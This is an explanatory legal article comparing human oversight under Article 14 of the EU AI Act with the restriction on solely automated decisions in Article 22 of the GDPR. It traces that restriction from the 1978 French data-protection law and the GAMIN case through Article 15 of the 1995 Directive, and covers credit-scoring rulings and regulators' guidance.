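# Article 14 of the EU AI Act and its origins in European data-protection law

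## Two legal ways to keep a human involved

Two European Union laws apply to an employer that lets software reject a job applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations may do with information about people, addresses whether a person took part in the decision. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which sets requirements for AI systems sold or used in the EU, addresses whether the software's maker built it, and the employer staffed it, so that a person could catch its errors. An employer can meet one of these tests without meeting the other.

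Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, each with safeguards. Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explained their reasons, gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the right covers (Official Journal text, on the website of UODO, the Polish data protection authority).

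Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems fall into categories that the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and must meet its strictest design requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision with amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets out what the overseers must be able to do, from understanding the system's limitations to halting it.

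### A restriction on decisions and a requirement for products

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision about a particular person, so an employer can own opaque scoring software without breaching it, though doing so may breach other parts of the GDPR. Although the article speaks of a "right", the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) treat it as a general prohibition that binds the organisation even if the person affected does nothing. The Working Party was the advisory body of Europe's national data protection regulators before the GDPR took effect. Its textual argument came from recital 71, which lists the cases in which decisions covered by Article 22 "should be allowed", because such a list makes little sense if the law allows them anyway.

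The prohibition reading matters in practice because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so a right they had to invoke would protect few of them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that people who don't know about the automation can hardly exercise their rights against it.

Article 14 sets requirements for a product. The vendor has to meet them before putting the system on the market, so a system can fall short before it has rejected any applicants. The related procedures also come from product law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, includes a "conformity assessment", the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements, and the CE marking, by which the maker declares that it does. Toys and electrical appliances carry the same mark. The Act's first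 article begins with the functioning of the EU's internal market, according to AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws.

Product law can require a manufacturer to fit an emergency stop on an industrial machine, but this gives nobody a right to have a particular job done by hand. Article 14 similarly includes a stop button, or a similar procedure, among the things an overseer may need, but gives the rejected applicant no claim of their own. It mentions affected people only as those whose health, safety or fundamental rights the oversight should protect. Levitina notes that under other articles of the Act, these people must be told that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them, and can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role.

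Complying with one rule therefore doesn't guarantee complying with the other. If the employer buys ranking software with a clear display, accurate warnings about its weaknesses and an override button, then sets it to send rejections overnight without human review, the software may well satisfy Article 14. But the rejections are still solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person reached without meaningful human involvement, so Article 22 applies to them. If instead a recruiter reads every application and makes up their own mind, while the software supplies only a number that nobody can interpret, the decisions fall outside Article 22(1), but the vendor may have breached Article 14.

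### Directives, regulations and the Court of Justice

EU legislators have used two kinds of law in this field, directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that every member state must achieve through its own legislation, so the wording, and often the strictness, varies from country to country. A regulation applies without being rewritten into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, and its closing words, reproduced in *Article 113 entry into force and application*, make it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

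Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) recount in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that by 1990 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, feared that diverging national data laws would obstruct trade between member states. It proposed a directive that year, and five years of negotiation led to the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Few companies complied, which Hoofnagle and colleagues attribute to the Directive's very low fines. They describe the GDPR, the regulation that replaced the Directive, as an extension and refinement of it with much stronger enforcement, and they see in the GDPR a clear preference for keeping humans in decision-making.

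The GDPR also has a constitutional basis. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, gives people a right to the protection of their personal data and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance.

Both laws leave important terms open to interpretation. The GDPR, for instance, does not define a "similarly significant" effect, although the Working Party thought that denying someone an employment opportunity could be one. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what such terms mean. A national court deciding a case can ask the Court how to interpret a provision of EU law, and then follows the answer in its decision. The Working Party's guidelines carry less weight than a judgment because they record how regulators interpret the law, and the Court is free to interpret it differently. Recitals are not binding by themselves either,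 but Hoofnagle and colleagues note that the Court sometimes refers to them in data protection cases.

### Who owes the duties, and who checks

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the recruitment example this is the employer. The AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that markets an AI system, or puts one into service, under its own name, whether it built the system itself or commissioned it from someone else. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The software vendor is therefore normally the provider, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own screening tool and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider.

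The company that rejected the applicant is therefore responsible for complying with Article 22, while the design duty in Article 14 falls on the software's provider, which may never learn the applicant's name. The provider builds some oversight measures into the software and identifies others for the company, as deployer, to put in place. According to Levitina, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and assign overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support for the work. She considers these duties weak because the Act does not expressly require deployers to show that their overseers are competent, so the requirement could end up existing only on paper.

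Two kinds of national regulator check compliance. A data protection authority is an independent body that enforces the GDPR by checking how organisations treat people's data. A market surveillance authority checks whether products, now including AI systems, meet EU requirements. The AI Act adopted this second type of regulator from a 2019 regulation on product checks in general.

### Profiling and automation bias

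Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition by reference. Profiling often leads to a solely automated decision, but each can occur without the other, and the Working Party gave examples of both. A speeding fine issued automatically from a camera image is an automated decision that need not involve profiling. It becomes a decision based on profiling if the authority has monitored the driver's habits over time and sets the fine accordingly. When a bank employee decides on a loan after looking at a computer-generated profile, the bank uses profiling but the decision is not solely automated. If the algorithm decides and the customer receives the decision without any prior and meaningful assessment by a person, the case falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

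Software that predicts how well a job applicant will perform is profiling that person, whether or not a recruiter reads the result. A filter that rejects all applicants without a driving licence probably isn't profiling them, even though it can also operate without human involvement.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 14 names it and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of it. The GDPR does not use the term, but the same problem arises there, for example when a recruiter accepts every ranking without a second look and so contributes nothing to the decision. The Working Party considered a decision solely automated even if someone is involved, when that person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

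Levitina adds that reviewers can err through undue distrust of the machine or through their own prejudices. She doubts that a vendor can do much about any of this. It can provide information and a good interface, but it mostly can't control the overseer's working conditions or cognitive abilities.

### Involvement, intervention and oversight

Three expressions in this area sound interchangeable, and the legal texts do not always keep them apart.

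*Meaningful human involvement* means that someone with the authority, competence and information to change an outcome takes part before it takes effect. This takes the decision outside Article 22(1). The Working Party wanted more than a token gesture. The person should consider all the relevant data, and the controller should record the extent and stage of human involvement in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

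*Human intervention* is the right, under Article 22(3), to have a person review a permitted automated decision after it has been made. The Working Party gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to sift them before a person can draw up a shortlist. If that sifting is lawful, an applicant rejected at this stage can still ask for a person to review the decision. The review may change the result, but a machine alone still made the original decision, so an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by offering an appeal.

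*Human oversight* is the AI Act's term for people's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk AI system. It applies for as long as the system is in use and need not concern any individual applicant. For example, an overseer who notices that the software has begun to mark down all applicants with foreign diplomas and switches it off has exercised oversight, even without reopening any rejections.

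Official usage is looser than this. In Recital 71, recruiting without "human intervention" means that nobody was involved beforehand. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* defines "automated" as carried out without human intervention, but also uses the phrase for the safeguard that follows a permitted decision. The Working Party asked for meaningful "oversight" of individual decisions years before the AI Act gave that word a separate role. Levitina calls both kinds of review "human intervention" and distinguishes them by timing, as *ex ante* or *ex post*. She considers the AI Act's oversight broader but less precisely defined than intervention under the GDPR, and suggests that Article 22 intervention might be one example of such oversight.

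### From 1978 to 2028

The restriction on decisions is much older than the design requirement. It appeared in a 1978 French law, passed into Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, and from there into Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act left Article 22 in place and added the design requirement.

Article 14 is already law, but nobody has to comply with it yet. In 2026 the EU changed the starting dates of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers. *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended provision, confirms the December 2027 date for the section that contains Article 14. Until then, Article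 22 is the only one of the two rules that a rejected applicant can rely on.

| Date | Law | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | French data-protection law | France restricts decisions about people taken by machine alone |
| 1995 | Data Protection Directive, Article 15 | The EU adopts a restriction for member states to write into national law |
| 27 April 2016 | GDPR, Article 22 | The EU adopts a directly applicable regulation to replace the Directive |
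| 25 May 2018 | GDPR, Article 22 | The GDPR begins to apply |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act, Article 14 | The EU adopts the design requirement; the Act enters into force on 1 August 2024 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Article 14 | The high-risk duties begin to apply to Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, Article 14 | The high-risk duties begin to apply to AI in products under Annex I |

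## The French law of 1978 and the 1995 Data Protection Directive

Articles 2 and 3 of France's data-protection law of 6 January 1978 contained the earliest version of the rule now in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 2, judges assessing someone's conduct could not base their decision on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile to assess conduct, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

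An employer broke Article 2 if it refused someone a promotion based only on a computer's profile of their conduct at work. If a manager had also weighed the matter, Article 2 did not protect the employee, but under Article 3 they could still ask what data and reasoning had produced the computer's result and dispute both.

The law grew out of the Tricot report of 1975, which a government commission wrote after a public outcry over Safari, a plan to link official files through a single identity number. Article 1 of the law went well beyond secrecy by requiring computing to serve every citizen and forbidding it to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or freedoms. The law also created a regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which took the words "human identity" seriously. According to its *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982), CNIL accepted a national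 register of persons in June 1981 but refused to let the government call the register's number a "national identity number", because CNIL rejected the idea of a single identifier.

### GAMIN and the selection of infants

A week after that opinion, on 16 June 1981, CNIL ruled on GAMIN, a Health Ministry system that picked out infants for medical and social follow-up. Under a 1970 law, doctors completed health certificates for children at eight days, nine months and twenty-four months, and GAMIN processed these certificates by computer. From 1973, the mother-and-child health services of 34 départements used it, and together they covered 60 per cent of the country's young children.

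The program applied a model with about 170 medical or social risk factors to the certificates. It then printed a sheet for each child it selected as a priority, and a doctor in the local service decided what to do. The ministry wanted to direct its staff to the families who most needed help and to make sure children with a detected disability or illness received treatment. It also planned to use the certificates for anonymous statistics and medical research.

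Public bodies needed CNIL's opinion before setting up a computer system that held data about named people, and could ask for one on systems that predated the law. The ministry applied in August 1980 and waited almost ten months while CNIL questioned officials and heard from trade unions and the professional bodies of doctors and midwives. CNIL wrote that few computer systems had caused such sharp and persistent anxiety.

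CNIL sided with the ministry on Article 2. It accepted that the printed sheet could count as a "profile", but considered it only one element in the doctor's decision, so the system did not break the rule against relying on a profile alone.

CNIL objected under Articles 1 and 3. It had reservations about letting a machine pre-select children for surveillance at all, and it doubted the model. Many practitioners thought the risk factors were too uncertain, and the ministry's national table of criteria was far from generally accepted, so départements applied local variants. Some entries on the certificates recorded facts, while others depended on the judgement of the doctor who filled them in. The program also generated new criteria by combining existing ones, and mixed medical information with data on the family's social and occupational position. Doctors completed the certificates unevenly,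 and processing took so long that local teams sometimes had to decide on a child before the sheet arrived.

CNIL's account of the Article 2 point relies on the doctor's place in the procedure. It doesn't say how often doctors departed from the computer's selection, and without that figure one can't judge whether they were deciding or merely confirming. A doctor's review also can't fully correct the pre-selection, because the doctor can overrule the program about a child it has flagged but may never look at a child it has passed over.

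CNIL gave an unfavourable opinion on GAMIN's main purposes but a favourable one on its use for anonymous statistics. Because the system was already running, CNIL gave the ministry until June 1982 to report what it had changed. The government could override an unfavourable opinion through a procedure before the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser and highest administrative court, but by then it had never done so. CNIL's *4e rapport annuel 1982 1983* contains a later opinion on the automated processing of health certificates at birth.

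In the first prominent test of the French rule, a doctor's presence was enough to satisfy Article 2, but the regulator, CNIL, stopped the system on other grounds. CNIL could object to the quality of the model because the 1978 law let it examine a public system as a whole, without waiting for a parent to complain about a decision.

### From the French law to Article 15

By the end of the 1980s the French regulator, CNIL, was considering expert systems, which were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning within a narrow field, using rules that human experts had supplied. These systems had some commercial success in that decade, although their rules often fitted messy situations badly (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*). CNIL's *9e rapport annuel 1988* took the view that Articles 2 and 3 already covered the new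 questions expert systems raised. A year later CNIL was more worried, and its *10e rapport annuel 1989* called for the greatest vigilance over expert systems in recruitment and over attempts to select university students through Minitel, the French online network that predated the web. The report warned against crediting the technology with decision-making virtues it plainly could not have.

Few other countries had a comparable rule. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a legal analysis of Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, names only Portugal and Spain, which passed theirs in 1991 and 1992. The European Commission nevertheless included the French idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, and the wording changed twice before the Directive was adopted.

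| Text | Form | Decisions covered | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, Article 2 | Prohibition | Court, administrative or private decisions that assess human conduct | For courts, any automated profile; for others, an automated profile alone |
| Commission proposal of 1990, Article 14(2) | Individual right | Administrative or private decisions that assess conduct | Automated processing alone, of data defining the person's profile or personality |
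| Amended proposal of 1992, Article 16(1) | Individual right | Administrative or private decisions that adversely affect the person | Automated processing alone, defining a personality profile |
| Directive 95/46/EC, Article 15(1) | Individual right | Decisions that have legal effects on the person or significantly affect them | Automated processing alone, of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects |

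The 1990 proposal dropped the French law's separate, stricter rule for courts and replaced its prohibition with a right of the individual. Later drafts changed what the right covered. In 1990 a decision had to involve an assessment of conduct. By 1995 conduct was only one example of the "personal aspects" that the processing might evaluate, alongside performance at work, creditworthiness and reliability. The final text also no longer required a personality profile, and it replaced "adversely affecting" with a requirement of legal or significant effects. Every draft kept the word "solely" or an equivalent.

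All of these versions applied only when someone used a profile to make a decision about a person, and did not restrict the making of profiles. Bygrave contrasts them with a companion 1990 proposal on telecommunications privacy, which would have barred operators from using subscriber data to build electronic profiles. The Commission removed that ban from later drafts, citing subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to member states what they can regulate adequately themselves.

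The Commission gave two somewhat different reasons for the rule. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It argued that people lose their influence over such decisions when a powerful institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow", the picture of them in its records.

In its explanatory memorandum of 1992, the Commission added that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight, thus abdicating his own responsibilities". This describes automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act named 32 years later. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly writes that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems infallible, because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case themselves, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

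The 1992 warning was about human decision-makers who trust the machine too much, but Article 15 restricted only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Commission tried to close this gap by explaining that it meant to prohibit the strict application of the system's results. Processing could assist a decision, but human judgement had to have its place.

Its examples, which Bygrave reproduces, show how demanding that was. An employer could not reject a job-seeker solely on the basis of a computerised psychological evaluation, or use such software to rank applicants by personality test alone. On this account, credit scoring was also close to the centre of what the rule was meant to cover. A lender could approve loans automatically based on a credit score, but if the score was negative, it had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until someone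 had carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

### The conditions in Article 15

According to Bygrave, Article 15(1) applied only if four conditions were met: someone had to make a decision, the decision had to have legal or otherwise significant effects on the person concerned, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and that processing had to be intended to evaluate certain personal aspects. He found that neither the Directive's recitals nor its drafting history did much to clarify these conditions.

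Bygrave read "decision" broadly. An organisation makes one when it adopts a position towards a person, for instance by granting or refusing a request, and calling the result a plan or advice doesn't exempt it from Article 15. But the result has to bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. Software can produce such a decision with no human present, as in his example of a web banner that changed its content according to a visitor's browsing history. He thought the program's logic resembled human reasoning closely enough to be treated as decision-making, and that in any case the person responsible for programming it could count as the decision-maker.

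A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties. "Significantly affects" is less clear, because it could refer to financial or other harm, or to how the person feels about the decision. Bygrave argued that people who felt that being judged by a machine insulted their dignity might be significantly affected for that reason alone, if a considerable number of others would find their reaction reasonable. He doubted that purely favourable decisions counted. A decision that left things as they were could count, as when psychological tests led an employer to hire none of the applicants. The Commission had said that sending a commercial brochure to a computer-selected list was too minor to fall under its 1992 draft, but Bygrave thought that some advertising might qualify, for example if a website charged one visitor more than another.

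Bygrave proposed a relative reading of "solely" in Article 15, under which a decision is solely automated if no person exercises real influence on its outcome. This includes a decision issued in an employee's name when nobody has actively assessed the computer's result. Bygrave's reason was that the article would have covered almost nothing if any human contribution were enough to exclude a decision, since people write the programs. The Article 29 Working Party interpreted the GDPR in much the same way seventeen years later.

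The last condition, evaluation of personal aspects, excluded cases that had little to do with a person's character. A cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account lacks funds does not evaluate personal aspects, but a bank computer that refuses one after analysing the customer's payment history does, because it is assessing creditworthiness. Bygrave found a pension decision based only on income and assets much less clear. He saw solid grounds for including such decisions, since these seemingly neutral figures can together form a rudimentary profile. A Norwegian official report had reached the opposite conclusion.

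A case that met all four conditions could still fall under an exception. Member states had to allow solely automated decisions if a law authorised them and provided safeguards. They also had to allow such decisions in connection with a contract if the person got what they asked for or was protected by suitable measures, such as an opportunity to put their point of view. Bygrave criticised the assumption that people who get what they asked for have nothing to complain about. Someone might gladly accept a loan without knowing that the bank's program had offered them worse terms than they deserved because it ignored part of their situation. An applicant hired on a personality test alone might have been suited to a better post.

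In Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection only required the controller to critically review the criteria behind the automated decision, not to change them or add others.

He compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its conditions was not met, and he thought common data practices of the time easily toppled it. He still valued the principle and wanted it in data protection laws around the world.

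### Why Article 15 had so little effect

Article 15 was hardly used in practice. FIDIS, a European research network on identity and information technology, looked for case law on it and found none. This may be partly because the fully automated decisions it described were uncommon. Bygrave observed in 2000 that they still seemed far from widespread. But computers were already helping to set credit ratings, insurance premiums and welfare entitlements, so people had many decisions they could have disputed if the rule applied to them.

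One obstacle was that the rule differed between countries. Its wording ("shall grant the right") let member states decide whether organisations had to refrain from such decisions or individuals had to object to them. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which follows EU data-protection law without being a member state, gave people a right they could choose to exercise. Bygrave regarded both approaches as permissible. An automated refusal could therefore be unlawful from the outset in Belgium but stand in Norway unless the person affected objected.

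The accompanying right to an explanation had also become narrower than its French model. Under Article 3 of the 1978 law, it had applied to any automated result used against a person. The Directive gave people access to the logic of automated processing "at least" for decisions covered by Article 15(1), so a member state could limit the right to those decisions. A recital added that access should not harm trade secrets or the copyright in the software, although this could not justify withholding all information. The narrower right put applicants in a difficult position, because they might need to know how the computer had influenced a decision to show that Article 15 applied.

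Companies had little to fear in the meantime. Hoofnagle and colleagues remark that fines on large data companies before the GDPR were often smaller than the yearly pay of one entry-level engineer. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could impose, for tracking users for advertising. The case did not involve Article 15, but it suggests how little a breach of data-protection law could cost one of the world's richest companies. A fine of this size would hardly have persuaded a bank to employ people to study rejected loan applications.

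The EU did not insist on the principle abroad either. Its "safe harbor" agreement of 2000 with the United States, which set the terms on which American companies could receive personal data from Europe, contained no equivalent of Article 15. The Article 29 Working Party had wanted one, although it classed the principle as an additional safeguard for certain kinds of processing rather than a basic one. Bygrave expected other non-European countries to escape the requirement too, and noted that proposed laws in Canada and Australia left it out.

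The easiest way for an organisation to avoid Article 15 was to have an employee look at each result, so that it could say its decisions were not solely automated. Under Bygrave's reading of "solely", a signature alone would not have been enough, but someone would have had to prove that the employee had no real influence, and the organisation held the evidence. The Directive did not specify how much time, information or authority the employee needed. CNIL had accepted the doctor's role in GAMIN without publishing any such test, but the doctor was a trained professional with a duty to the child. A clerk working through a list of credit refusals could less plausibly claim to be exercising judgement, but the clerk's involvement could still take the decisions outside Article 15.

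### The German ruling of 2014

Credit scoring added a further complication, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that decides on the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplies lenders with scores meant to predict whether people will pay their debts. On 28 January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in a dispute over these scores, treating the score as mere preparation for a decision that a human would still make.

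The ruling has a basis in the structure of Article 15. In Bygrave's analysis, a decision must bind its maker to some degree, and a credit agency that sends a number to a bank has not committed itself to granting or refusing a loan. If a bank employee then considers the number together with the rest of the application, the bank's decision is not solely automated either. Both companies can therefore plausibly argue that the rule doesn't apply to them.

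Suppose that the bank's staff refuse every applicant whose score is below a certain number. On the relative reading of "solely", the bank is then making solely automated decisions, and a refused applicant could object to the bank. But the bank may know nothing about how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but if its work is only preparation, the applicant can't use the rule on automated decisions to make the agency explain or reconsider the score.

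This differed sharply from the Commission's position in 1992, when it gave credit scoring as an example of processing the rule should restrain and asked for a person to study the negative cases. The Directive also listed creditworthiness among the personal aspects it covered. The German court treated the human decision as a later step, so it could place the score outside the rule without examining how much the person would add. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite view under the GDPR in 2023, for cases where lenders draw strongly on SCHUFA's scores.

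## Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Directive on 25 May 2018. Its first paragraph restricts solely automated decisions, and the other three deal with exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) cites a comparison of the article to Swiss cheese, in which the large holes are the rule's limits and exceptions.

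### The four conditions

Article 22(1) applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

The GDPR does not define a "decision", although under recital 71 it may include a "measure". The Court of Justice read the term broadly in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

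Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This is still the condition an organisation can most easily put in doubt, by having an employee sign off on the results, as it was under Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive.

Automated processing may or may not include profiling. As Lazcoz and de Hert point out, a profile doesn't bring a case under Article 22 if it has no significant consequences for the person.

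A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, such as when an authority denies housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting as examples of "similarly significant" effects. The Article 29 Working Party suggested asking whether the decision considerably affects the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. It thought most targeted advertising fell below this threshold, but that repeated advertisements for high-interest loans might meet it if they were aimed at someone in financial difficulty.

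The District Court of Amsterdam used similar criteria in disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, the court considered how sensitive the data or inferences were, whether the effects were temporary or permanent, how they influenced the drivers' conduct, and how much money was at stake.

### Who counts as a human reviewer

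In February 2018, the Working Party revised its guidelines, which lawyers often call WP251 after their document number. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators cooperate under the GDPR, endorsed them in May 2018.

WP251 warns that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A token gesture by someone without the authority and competence to change the decision is not enough. For example, a bank clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from a credit score lacks the authority, and one who may overrule the score but sees only the final number has little basis for doing so.

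The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no rate at which reviewers should disagree with the software, so inadequate review can be hard to prove. If a reviewer approves 99 of 100 results, the software may be accurate or the reviewer may not be reading the files, and the approval rate alone can't show which.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that Article 22 may still apply when a human reviewer has the power and competence to decide, because reviewers also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendations. It bases this on a Portuguese regulator's decision about a university's exam-monitoring software and on court cases involving Dutch gun licence applicants and Austrian jobseekers. The Dutch data protection authority has since drawn up more detailed criteria for meaningful human involvement.

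Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR gives people no right to be told about, or to contact, the human whose involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22. The person affected may therefore never find out whether any real review took place. A rejected applicant who suspects that the reviewer simply approved the automated result has to challenge the review without being able to see it.

### The three exceptions

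The contract exception in Article 22(2) covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller. The Working Party interpreted "necessary" narrowly. An automated decision wasn't necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal effectively by a less intrusive method. But the Working Party accepted that automation could be necessary when there were too many cases for routine human involvement to be practical.

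The exception for laws lets the EU or a member state authorise automated decisions, for example to detect fraud or tax evasion. Such a law must contain suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, but the GDPR does not specify these measures. Lazcoz and de Hert report that member states have chosen different safeguards and disagreed about how much automation the exception permits. Some of the national variation that weakened Article 15 has therefore survived in a regulation meant to apply uniformly.

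Explicit consent requires a clear statement that the person accepts the automated decision. Under the GDPR's general rules, consent must also be freely given. This makes consent an awkward basis for automated decisions in recruitment, because an applicant who expects to be rejected for refusing has little real choice.

### Human intervention and the limit on sensitive data

When a controller relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. According to the Working Party, the reviewer must be able to change the result and should thoroughly assess all relevant data, including anything the person has added. The controller normally has one month to respond to a request.

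Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan because the applicant's income fell sharply last year. The applicant asks for a review and explains that they were on parental leave. A reviewer who only checks that the software applied its rules correctly will confirm the refusal, but WP251 calls for a reviewer who considers the explanation and is free to grant the loan. The GDPR doesn't guarantee a favourable outcome, though a dissatisfied applicant can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

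These safeguards do not apply automatically when a law authorises the decision, so the person depends on whatever protection that law provides. Article 22(3) also omits one safeguard that appears in recital 71, an explanation of the decision. Since recitals are not binding, lawyers have had to look for a right to an explanation elsewhere in the GDPR.

Article 22(4) further restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. Even if an automated decision is otherwise permitted, the controller may base it on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the controller must also protect the person's rights. An insurer that automatically sets premiums from medical records therefore can't rely on the contract exception alone.

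Foodinho, a food-delivery company, used algorithms to manage its riders. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the Italian data protection authority fined it €2.6 million in 2021, partly because the company relied on contractual necessity without providing the safeguards that paragraph 3 requires. An organisation can therefore break the law by omitting these safeguards even when an exception applies.

### Information, access and impact assessment

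Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people in advance about solely automated decisions with significant effects. Controllers must give meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 15 lets people request the same information later.

The Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators and courts expected the advance notice to describe the system in general, but required an explanation of the particular result when someone asked for access. In two Austrian cases and one Icelandic case about credit or marketing scores, the regulators ordered the controllers to disclose information including the parameters or input variables, their effect on the score, and why the person received that score.

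However, authorities generally applied the detailed information duties only to decisions covered by Article 22. Under the 1995 Directive, the applicant needed information about the software to show that the rule applied, and this difficulty has therefore partly persisted.

The duty to carry out an impact assessment, in which the controller examines the risks of its processing beforehand, applies more widely than Article 22. Article 35 requires an assessment for systematic and extensive evaluations of people that lead to significant decisions. It isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer can't avoid the assessment by adding a human reviewer.

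Lazcoz and de Hert want to use this duty to make human involvement enforceable. They consider Article 22 weak as an individual right because the person affected can learn little about the reviewer. The controller could document in the impact assessment what the reviewer does, keep checking whether the review has any effect, and show the evidence to the regulator. This would put the burden on the organisation that holds the records. The approach would still depend on regulators requesting those records and distinguishing a real review from a well-documented formality.

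A breach of Article 22, or of the information and access duties, can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. The maximum for failing to carry out a required impact assessment is half as high.

### What changed from the 1995 text

| | Article 15 of the 1995 Directive | Article 22 of the GDPR |
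|---|---|---|
| Processing | Automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects | Any automated processing, including profiling |
| Effects | Legal or significant | Legal or similarly significant |
| Contracts | Allowed if the person got what they asked for or had suitable protection | Allowed only if necessary, and always with safeguards |
| Consent | No exception | Exception for explicit consent |
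| Minimum safeguards | None fixed; an opportunity to state one's view was an example | Human intervention, stating one's view and contesting, for contracts and consent |
| Sensitive data | No separate limit in the article | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest |

The legislators dropped the requirement to evaluate personal aspects. That requirement had made Bygrave unsure about a pension decision based only on income and assets. The legislators also stopped treating customers as needing no protection once their request was granted. A borrower who gets a loan on poor terms can now ask for human intervention if the decision affects them significantly enough.

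Two changes favoured controllers. The consent exception gave them a new ground for automating decisions, and the word "similarly" meant that a non-legal effect had to be comparable in seriousness to a legal one. This wording makes it harder to defend Bygrave's suggestion that an affront to dignity might be a sufficient effect.

### Prohibition or right

The legislators kept the phrase that Belgium and Norway had interpreted differently under the Directive: a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" such a decision. If this creates only a right to object, a company has to deal only with people who complain. If it creates a prohibition, a regulator can act on any such decision that no exception covers, without waiting for a complaint.

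The wording supports the narrower reading. Article 22 belongs to the chapter on the rights of the individual, in a section whose title begins with "Right to object". Elsewhere in the GDPR, the legislators stated prohibitions plainly, as in the rule that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited". They did the same in Directive 2016/680, the data-protection law for police and criminal justice authorities, adopted on the same day. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 has no exceptions for contracts or consent, since such exceptions would make little sense for criminal suspects.

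The structure of Article 22 suggests that it is a prohibition. If it only gave people a right to object, a controller would hardly need explicit consent for something it could do anyway until the person objected. The exceptions would also lose most of their purpose, because people would have much the same protection with or without them. Someone whose case fell outside the exceptions could object and have a human decide, and someone under the contract or consent exception could obtain human intervention under paragraph 3. The Working Party's argument from recital 71 fits this structure.

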